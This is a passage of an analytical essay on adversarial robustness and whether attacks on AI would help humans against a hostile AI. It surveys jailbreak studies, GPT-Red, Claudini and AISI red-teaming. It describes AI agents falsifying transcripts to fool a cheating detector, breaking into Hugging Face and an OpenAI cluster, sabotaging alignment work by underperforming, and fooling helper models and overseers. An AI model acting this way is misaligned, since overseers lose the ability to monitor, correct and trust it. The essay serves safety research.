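When a jailbreak works, the model usually remains competent and does something it could already do. The attacker has only got past a tendency to refuse that developers added late in training. A hostile AI would presumably have no such tendency when pursuing its own plans. Its skill at pursuing them would come from the long training that made it capable, and the experiments on refusals give no reason to think that a few well-chosen tokens could remove that skill. If so, thousands of successful jailbreaks might be evidence about refusals and very little else. As far as jailbreaks are concerned, this is probably the best argument for the second position.

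Shallow refusals don't explain the rest of the record, though. Of the 52 defences in the five studies of broken defences, 32 protected image classifiers, which have no refusals to remove. An attack that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole damages its ability to do its only task.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An agent that sends money to a stranger has mistaken the stranger's instruction for its user's, which looks like incompetence. But it also obeys because developers trained it to follow instructions, and an AI with its own aims would have less reason to follow instructions in an email. People fighting such an AI might do better to feed it false information than false orders. The agent studies tested hidden instructions, so their high success rates are weaker evidence about a hostile AI than they first appear.

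### What a serious effort might achieve

So far, little has depended on robustness. The FAR.AI essay observed in 2023 that few people were losing large sums to attacks on AI systems. It argues that once a large part of the world economy ran on AI, spending on robustness could match all of today's spending on information security, or even a national defence budget. Automating research with AI would also make the work cheaper. The past decade of mostly academic effort would then be a poor guide to what defenders could do.

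Ordinary software gives some hope that defences can improve. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a stranger take control of a computer remotely, but most attackers can no longer find them. Machine-learning systems are often far easier to attack.

But attackers would have more resources too, because valuable AI systems are valuable targets and automated researchers can look for attacks as well as defences. The essay therefore treats a constant balance between the two sides as a natural default. On its view, the systems of 2040 are unlikely to be vulnerable to attacks from 2020 but could well be vulnerable to new ones.

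Companies would spend money on defences mostly to stop criminals and careless customers from misusing their products. A hostile AI that developed from one of those products would inherit the defences without paying for them. One that appeared before the spending had produced strong defences would have to find its own researchers and computing power to build them.

### The example of cryptography

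Cryptography shows that defenders can lose for a very long time and then win. The FAR.AI essay recounts that people used ciphers for thousands of years, but none could withstand serious analysis. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany both broke many of each other's codes. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001 and has survived intense scrutiny since, so anyone who predicted from the record in 1945 that codes would always fail would have been wrong. The essay concludes that defenders could also win eventually in machine learning, if there are solutions that are hard to find but extremely hard to break once found.

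The analogy with cryptography is weakest on why the defenders won. A cipher relies on a secret key, and every extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. DES, with 56-bit keys, has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, while AES, with keys of at least 128 bits, has at least 3 × 10³⁸. Searching through all of them takes almost 5 × 10²¹ times as long for the shortest AES key as for DES, yet the defender's computer does only slightly more work. Researchers have found no comparable setting in adversarial robustness that makes attacks infeasible with little extra computation. A neural network also has no secret key, so nothing about it is hidden from an attacker who has its weights.

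Cryptographers also choose their problem. They design a cipher from scratch to do one precisely defined job, and they can discard any design that looks weak. A neural network has to learn its behaviour from data and handle whatever inputs it receives, and for most of what it does nobody can write down exactly what counts as a mistake.

Narrow games are a closer match, because their rules define exactly what counts as losing. A program that searches every possible continuation plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent can exploit it. The same method needs far too much computation for most games, and the FAR.AI essay says that even a limit on losses will probably be much harder to achieve in open-ended settings. Whether any such limit is possible in those settings is partly a mathematical question.

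Computers remained insecure after good ciphers became available, because attackers turned to software, passwords and people. If a hostile AI had a defence for its inputs as strong as AES, people could still attack the machines it ran on.

### An AI that repairs itself

Even if people never solve the problem, a capable AI might solve it for itself. Adam Gleave gave this reason in his 2023 reply to the LessWrong reader for thinking that attacks might be useful only briefly. He expected transformative AI systems to improve themselves until they were robust, if robustness is achievable in practice. He still saw some value in attacks as an early warning.

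The argument depends heavily on whether the AI's weaknesses have a practical repair, because without one even a very capable AI couldn't fix them. It would also have trouble knowing when its repairs were complete. In a 2017 experiment cited in the FAR.AI essay, adversarial training hid a network's weaknesses from the usual attacks but not from attacks built using another model. An AI that tested its repairs only with its own attacks could wrongly believe it was safe, as many human designers have believed of their systems. However, it might know its own weaknesses better than any outsider, and recognising an attack may be easier than inventing one.

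Retraining might also change the aims that the AI was trying to protect, so the AI might put up with some known weaknesses for a while. Gleave's conclusion also doesn't specify how short a time would be too short. A few weeks might be enough for investigators with a prepared attack but not for people starting from nothing.

### Two forecasts

The FAR.AI essay's March 2023 odds on adversarial robustness combine several of these arguments. The essay gives a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI, a 45% chance of one afterwards and a 35% chance of none. These figures imply an 80% chance that the problem is still open when transformative AI arrives and, if it is, a 56% chance of a later solution. The essay therefore gives some support to both sides, because its odds imply that systems will probably be vulnerable at first but robust eventually.

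Its definition of "solved" is deliberately loose, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. Attackers could still temporarily divert most of an AI's resources, as long as they did no permanent harm and eventually ran out of such tricks. A hostile AI that met this standard could therefore suffer serious delays. The numbers are also subjective and several years old, and they concern a problem that a whole research community is trying to solve, not the odds that a single AI could solve it alone and in secret.

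*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific prediction. It is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems come to outperform people at everything. In July 2027 the company releases a model that is "extremely robust to jailbreaks". This is weaker than saying that jailbreaks will become impossible, which people sometimes take the scenario to predict. A passage set in August does say that jailbreaks "have been hammered out", but there OpenBrain is reassuring the President, and in the same reassurance it calls its systems fully obedient, which turns out to be false.

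The July claim is also conditional: terrorists can't get much use out of the model while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. Shortly before the release, outside evaluators had retrained it on biological weapons data and found it frighteningly effective, and the government fears what would happen if the weights got out. The scenario's model is therefore robust against people who can only send it messages, but not against people who can change its weights. This is at least consistent with how easily Qi and colleagues trained refusals away.

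In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel responds to a report that the US government would let Anthropic reopen access to its Fable model if the company made it "un-jailbreakable". He argues that developers can reduce the risk of jailbreaks and keep it low but can't eliminate it, just as nobody can make a house impossible to burgle. A very low risk may be acceptable when the concern is ordinary misuse. But people fighting a hostile AI would be the attackers, and a defence that fails once in a million attempts could still give them what they need if they had millions of attempts.

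The order of events in *AI 2027* suggests that jailbreaks may not help humans against a hostile AI. OpenBrain's models become robust to them in July, and Agent-4, the first model that deliberately works against the company, appears in September. By then Gleave's short period has already ended, at least for jailbreaks, and the AI doesn't have to repair anything because OpenBrain has already done it.

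Kokotajlo and Lifland are less confident about training in their notes to the scenario. They say companies can't rule out that a model follows its rules in familiar situations but behaves differently when it meets something sufficiently new, such as a jailbreak. Hostile aims that came from training could likewise hold in some situations and not in others. In the story, though, the researchers catch Agent-4 without a clever message. They find that its alignment work improves when they add random noise to copies of it, as if it had been using some of its ability for sabotage, and tools that read its internal activity keep raising alarms.

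## The case that a hostile AI would gain the attacker's advantage too

A hostile AI could also attack the many machine-learning systems that its human opponents would depend on, whereas both earlier positions assume that humans attack and the AI defends. A real Agent-4, for instance, would have a strong reason to try to fool the tools that help to catch it in *AI 2027*. On this third position, the long list of broken defences suggests a disadvantage for whichever side is worse at attacking or has more to defend, which may well be the human side.

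A hostile AI could attack the AI systems that people use to train and check it, people's own judgement, or ordinary software.

### Helper systems

The worry about AI systems on the human side comes from the FAR.AI essay on vulnerable machine-learning systems. Most plans for building a safe AI use a helper model to train or check the main system. A common helper is a reward model. People can't rate every answer a language model writes during training, so developers collect some human ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to rate the rest. The main system then learns to write answers that score well.

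Write r(x, y) for the helper's score for answer y to request x, and π for the main system's way of choosing answers. Training looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

Training the main system to score well with the helper is close to the problem an attacker solves, with the helper's score in place of the classifier's loss. Training rewards an answer that the helper overrates as much as one that deserves the same score. The main system can therefore end up exploiting the helper without being hostile or even very capable, because the training process searches for the exploits.

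Reward models for language do give high scores to some gibberish, even when developers keep updating them. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the system's earlier behaviour, π₀:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

D_KL is the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the old, and β sets the size of the penalty. A large β keeps answers close to the kind the helper is fairly trustworthy on, but the main system also learns less.

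The essay rates five approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ratings are subjective and date from 2023.

| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the AI's answers | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistants help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| AI learns to copy human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
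| Copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools test or inspect the AI | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The last row is the most relevant to an AI that is already hostile. An inspection tool gives the AI no training signal, and the AI may not know which tests it faces. If the tool reads the AI's weights, the AI can influence the reading only indirectly. But a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model over one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and test again, which gives the AI more chances to pass. If a check catches 90% of dangerous versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous versions passes is about 65%.

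Cutting the AI off from the internet doesn't solve this, because the helper has to interact with the AI to inspect it. Limiting what the AI knows about the helper might work better. But the essay warns against relying on secrecy, because researchers have often fooled models they couldn't see inside.

People can correct a helper's mistakes if they notice them in time, but they don't always notice. The essay mentions a training process that taught a machine to look as if it were grasping an object, which satisfied the human judges. That wasn't deliberate, and a system that tried to mislead people could presumably do it better.

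### Human judgement

Images altered to fool neural networks also affect people slightly, but persuasion is a more practical method for an AI that can write. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI persuaded people more effectively than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to succeed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had a stronger record of persuading others. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

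In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
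|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

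AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The cap also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Perhaps most worrying for people who have to judge whether an AI is telling the truth, listeners could hardly detect false claims. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied.

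The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. They found that neither AI nor humans had a lasting effect on donations. A short-lived effect might still be enough for an AI that needs someone to approve one request immediately.

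These experiments fall far short of showing that a hostile AI could talk its way past its overseers. The listeners were paid volunteers with little at stake, and nobody had warned them about their partner. Overseers would know they were dealing with an AI and might already distrust it. They could also limit the length and speed of its messages, which eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters in the study. But even with those limits, the AI matched the best human group, and a hostile AI might be able to try to persuade many different people.

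### Ordinary software

AI agents also broke into computer systems without authorisation in 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other during a July security test set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents used leaked credentials and flaws in conventional software, so the incident is evidence that AI can attack well, but it isn't evidence about adversarial examples.

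The agents' apparent motive is closer to the worry about helpers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They believed that a model would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents put days of work into defeating this check, but OpenAI had never set it up. This suggests that keeping an AI ignorant of how people check it can make it waste a lot of effort.

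### AI systems that attack other models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human contestants did better than automated search, which suggested that people were still better at attacking language models. They may have lost that lead within a year. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models, mainly by prompt injection.

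GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for making a defender fail, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found a new one. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent main models.

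To compare AI attackers with human ones, Wallace and colleagues had AI systems write new attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 competition where human red-teamers had attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could try its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red, which could also test its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans.

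Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in general, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The competition supplied the scenarios, so the comparison didn't test the ability to come up with them. However, GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

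OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. On one difficult class of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Resistance was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, on attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training.

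These are large improvements, and they count against the idea that attackers always stay ahead. But the tests come from the company that makes the model, and in several of them the attacker also supplied the training attacks. A different attacker, designed to beat GPT-5.6, might do considerably better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that "robustness remains far from solved".

GPT-Red writes attacks, whereas the AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) wrote algorithms that generate attacks. Researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. The agent proposed a new algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power, studied the result and tried again, mostly without human help.

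One target was a safety filter from OpenAI. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen, its best algorithm got past the filter 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm. Another target was a large model protected by MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The best new algorithms succeeded every time, while the best earlier one succeeded 82% of the time, even after careful tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on unrelated models, using the artificial task of forcing a model to produce random text.

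The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted the settings, and they did much worse when the researchers gave them only one earlier algorithm to start from. *Claudini* presents these results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because the set-up made it hard to test half-finished ideas. It also cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, in which the best agents broke only 21% of real defences for image classifiers. AI attackers were improving quickly, but they relied mostly on methods that people had written.

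The algorithms in *Claudini* also need the target model's weights. A hostile AI running on a company's servers wouldn't normally have the weights of the models that monitor it, but the company would have the weights of both the AI and its monitors. Progress on this kind of attack may therefore help humans more, at least until the AI steals some weights or copies itself elsewhere.

### When both sides have AI attackers

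Humans would have AI attackers too. Human researchers have already used GPT-Red and the agents in *Claudini* to find attacks. If AI becomes better than people at finding attacks, people can use it against a hostile system, so the hostile system wouldn't necessarily gain the advantage.

This is a good reply, but it means that human ingenuity would matter less and the conflict would mostly be between AI systems. The outcome would depend on how strong the human side's systems were, how attack success changes with the capability gap, and whether people could rely on their own systems.

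People can probably tolerate unreliable attackers more easily than unreliable defenders. If an AI claims to have found a way to make a hostile system reveal its plans, people can test the method, but it is much harder to check a monitor that reports nothing suspicious. An AI attacker could still deliberately underperform, as Agent-4 appears to do with its alignment work in *AI 2027*. That would be a serious risk if the best available attacker were closely related to the hostile system.

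The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how reliable the systems on the human side were in 2026. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, far too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the work to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". A hostile AI that could predict which agents would read its transcripts might write them to mislead those agents. However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the failure was largely due to OpenAI running the test without those safeguards.

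AI systems can also mislead each other. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents can be manipulated, because they didn't consistently treat goals passed on by other agents as untrusted. A hostile AI might use this weakness to recruit the systems guarding it. If the hostile AI consisted of many cooperating agents, humans might be able to exploit the same weakness by posting false instructions.

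To address the problem of unreliable helpers, the FAR.AI essay favours fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the systems involved are vulnerable. In 2023 it described this approach as neglected and plausibly achievable, but it offered no finished method.

### If nobody ever solves robustness

The essay also considers what might happen if even the most capable AI systems remain permanently vulnerable to attack. In its example, an AI is aligned with people's interests, but attackers can trick it into acting against them. The attackers might be states with their own AI systems or a misaligned AI that is already deployed. Since no technical defence would be good enough, each side would need some other form of protection.

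They might not find one, in which case AI systems would go on exploiting each other. Conflict usually destroys a lot of value, but the essay suggests that this kind might consist largely of systems taking resources from one another. That would be less destructive than a conventional war, though some people would still lose their resources.

Deterrence is another possibility. A state that could badly damage its rivals' systems, and expected the same in return, might limit itself to spying or to narrow attacks such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The essay describes this balance as unstable. A nuclear missile can be traced to its launch site, but it's often hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack, and far more groups can launch one. Deterring a hostile AI could be harder still, because it might have copies in unknown places and less to lose from retaliation.

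The systems and their owners might instead agree not to attack each other, since most of them would lose from a conflict. AI systems could in principle go further than countries do in arms control, by modifying themselves so that they provably could not attack any other signatory. This would be hard to verify, because a cheating system could try to fool the inspectors, who would probably be using vulnerable AI systems of their own.

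Finally, one system might get so far ahead that weaker attackers couldn't seriously threaten it. According to the essay, this might be better than constant conflict, despite the danger of concentrating so much power. Whether it would be better for humans depends on whose system it was, because a hostile AI with the same lead would be just as well protected from them. Developers who saw the conflict coming might jointly build a single system that balanced their interests. The essay compares this to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it never took effect.

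## Do more capable models resist attack better?

If both sides can attack, the outcome of a conflict between humans and a hostile AI depends partly on whether more capable AIs are harder to attack. Two sets of results from 2025 seem to conflict on this. In one, language models' attacks on other language models mostly failed when the target was clearly more capable than the attacker. In the other, human experts broke every system they tested, and the more capable systems were hardly any more robust.

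### Attack success and the capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak each other. They tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs across different model families, sizes and abilities. The attackers imitated human red-teamers, writing messages in ordinary language and trying again when the target refused.

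More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers also tended to do better if they scored well on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. This suggests that this kind of jailbreaking depends partly on persuasion, so we might expect a weak persuader to struggle against a strong target.

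Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts the attack success rate from the capability gap:

$$\text{logit}(\text{success}) = k \times \text{gap} + b, \qquad k = 1.73, \quad b = -0.79$$

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap is the logit of the attacker's benchmark score minus the logit of the target's score, so it is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target's score is higher.

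Take a human attacker with a score of 0.898, or 89.8%, and a target with a score of 0.95. Their logits are 2.18 and 2.94, which makes the gap about −0.77. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, and a logit of −2.12 corresponds to a success rate of about 11%. The same calculation for other targets gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success for the human |
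|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

The human would succeed half the time against a target that scores about 0.85, somewhat below the human's own level. If the curve holds for much stronger systems, human attackers will be of little use against them, as the second position predicts.

The figures for human attackers are an extrapolation, because every attacker in the experiment was a language model. They also assume that an exam score predicts a person's skill at jailbreaking, but someone who has spent two years breaking models may be much better at it than a professor with a higher score. The estimates are also very sensitive to small differences in score near the top of the scale. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more than five, but even a few errors in the benchmark's answer key would make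 that difference impossible to measure reliably.

The experiment counted an attack as successful if any of 25 tries worked, which is few for a serious attacker. It also left out gradient-based attacks. The programs that run these attacks couldn't pass any exam, so the formula can't measure a meaningful gap in ability between them and their targets, yet they have been beating far more complicated neural networks for over a decade. Finally, some early Llama models were unusually robust for their scores, so something other than ability must also have mattered.

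### What human experts found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red team poses as malicious users and tries to get answers that break the developer's rules. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the team found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

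Breaking some of these systems had become much harder, though. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. Xander Davies, a member of the red team, gave further comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

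| What AISI compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of harmful request to one model | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The second row is hard to explain by ability, because the same model resisted attack for about five hours on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Its developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

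Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough that nobody could make them say harmful things. To check, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI. The relationship had an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies describes the trend as positive but weak, and far weaker than the fortyfold rise in expert time.

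AISI attributes that rise mostly to money and effort. Companies trained models to reason about their safety rules, added separate classifiers to detect harmful exchanges, and worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. A more capable model may be easier to attack if its developer doesn't also improve the surrounding defences. For example, an attacker could talk to the model in a language or code that it understands but a weaker monitor doesn't.

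Davies himself calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the expert is and whether they get lucky. The fortyfold figure also comes from only one pair of systems. Davies reports that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. If the attackers improved between the two tests, the second system may be more than forty times as hard to break as the first.

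### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. The curve from Panfilov and colleagues predicts how often a limited effort succeeds, whereas AISI's experts kept going until they had a jailbreak and recorded how long it took. A system can become much more robust against limited efforts and still be jailbroken every time by experts who keep trying.

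As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker works in batches of 25 tries and each batch has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. A success then takes about 80 tries on average if the chance per batch is 31%, about 230 if it is 11%, and about 3,650 if it is 0.7%. The fall from 31% to 0.7% therefore means roughly 46 times as many tries. This is close to AISI's fortyfold increase, but the two figures come from quite different attackers, so the match means little. The assumption of equal chances is also unrealistic, partly because some requests may never succeed. Still, a persistent attacker could succeed against a model that defeats nearly every short attack.

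The attackers also differed. In the experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, each attacking language model worked alone, while AISI's correlation uses attacks selected from a public competition, in which many people could try different ideas. A crowd's best attacks are probably far better than those of its average member, so the correlation may hide a benefit of capability that would appear against a single attacker. The correlation would also be weaker if the models in the competition were close together in ability.

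AISI's results give some direct evidence about attacking a system that knows more than the attacker. The best models scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions, and biology was one of the most heavily defended subjects in its jailbreak tests, but the red team still broke every system. Knowing more about a subject evidently doesn't stop a model from revealing what it knows. But these models were not more capable than people overall. In mid-2025 the best of them completed software tasks that take a person an hour only a little over 40% of the time, so AISI's experts weren't facing anything like a superintelligence.

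Developers' effort makes both findings harder to interpret. The companies that build the most capable models often also spend the most on safety training, so that spending may explain some of the resistance that the curve links to capability. The unusually robust early Llama models fit this explanation. AISI's account has a similar weakness because AISI did not run an experiment that changed only the investment, though its comparison of two subjects within one model comes fairly close.

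General ability alone probably helps a model resist attack a little, and targeted defence probably helps much more. If so, to resist attack well, a hostile AI would have to do the defensive work itself or keep the benefit of its developer's work. It could easily lose some of that benefit, because the classifiers are separate systems that the company runs, and an AI that copied itself to other computers would leave them behind unless it copied them too.

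### Results from 2026

AISI's trends report covers models released up to October 2025. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do much of the work, the expert hours measured earlier are no longer a good guide to the resources an attack requires. AISI had not published a second trends report by October 2026, so it isn't clear whether expert times have kept rising.

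For AI agents, the evidence still doesn't show a steady improvement with capability. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models against prompt injection. On average, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. By the judge's count, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three, in 8.4%.

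GPT-5-Nano's result doesn't necessarily mean that it was better at judging suspicious text, because a weak agent may miss a malicious instruction or try to follow it and fail. Low attack success rates can also come from the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short.

In a smaller comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to be more robust. The rank correlation between size and attack success across seven models was −0.64, but with so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time. Size is also a poor guide to how well an individual model resists attack. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, but only 17.2% and 18.4% of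 the time against two Llama models with 8 billion. They succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with only 3 billion.

Some difference in how the companies trained these models probably matters more than a difference of a billion parameters. In the same study, a simple reminder of the model's responsibilities in the prompt cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on one of the Llama models. These figures are provisional because they rest on 20 prompts per model and an automatic judge with known defects. Nobody checked whether the reminder also made the models refuse harmless requests.

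The largest recent gains also followed deliberate work, when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 was presumably also more capable than GPT-5.1, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the training from that of capability, though the training targeted exactly the kind of attack on which the model improved.

### Larger models and more computing power

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of size from that of safety training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) attacked language models of many sizes on several classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. This agrees with AISI's view that more capable models aren't automatically more robust.

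They also found that attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, against both undefended models and models with adversarial training. Larger models learned to resist from fewer adversarial examples, but each example took more computing power to process, and larger models needed more computing power overall to reach the same robustness.

For every model that Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker could offset an increase in the defender's compute with a proportionally smaller increase of its own. Suppose, for example, that whenever the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only 1.5 times as much as before to keep the same success rate. After ten doublings, the defender is using 1,024 times its original compute and the attacker only about 58 times. Attacks now take more compute than they did at the start, but the defender is falling further behind.

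However, the balance appeared to move towards the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually have the advantage. This is some of the better evidence for the second position, since a hostile AI would presumably be far larger than the models in this study. But applying it to such an AI means extrapolating from classification tasks to a system that acts in the world. The AI would also need enough computing power to train itself against attacks, and it might have trouble getting that unnoticed.

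Image classifiers provide a longer record. In 2017, the best CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about 46% accurate under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%, a record at the time, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They also fitted curves to show how robustness depends on model size and the amount and quality of training data. The curves rise slowly and level off at around 90%, and getting much closer to that limit by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computing power.

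Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, similar to the ceiling for models. Some of the attacks had changed the small pictures so much that the original label was no longer right, so part of the models' apparent failure is a flaw in the test. The gap between 74% and 90% is real, though, and remains large after years of work on tiny pictures with only ten possible labels.

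### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computing power when it answers, by reasoning for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps a model resist attack. The researchers, from OpenAI, used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave neither any adversarial training for the tasks. In some of the tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

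Most attacks worked less often when the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. This result is unusually relevant to a hostile AI because a wrong answer in arithmetic is a failure of competence rather than of refusal. An AI that suspected an attack could reason for longer instead of retraining itself and risking a change to its aims.

However, longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether the model's rules allowed a request, because an attacker could look for wording that exploited a loophole. Zaremba and colleagues also found attacks on the reasoning itself, in which an attacker can try to make the model think less or can draw it into long, useless trains of thought. The second might be very useful to people fighting a hostile AI, because an AI that wastes its time and computing power is less dangerous even if nobody has taken control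 of it.

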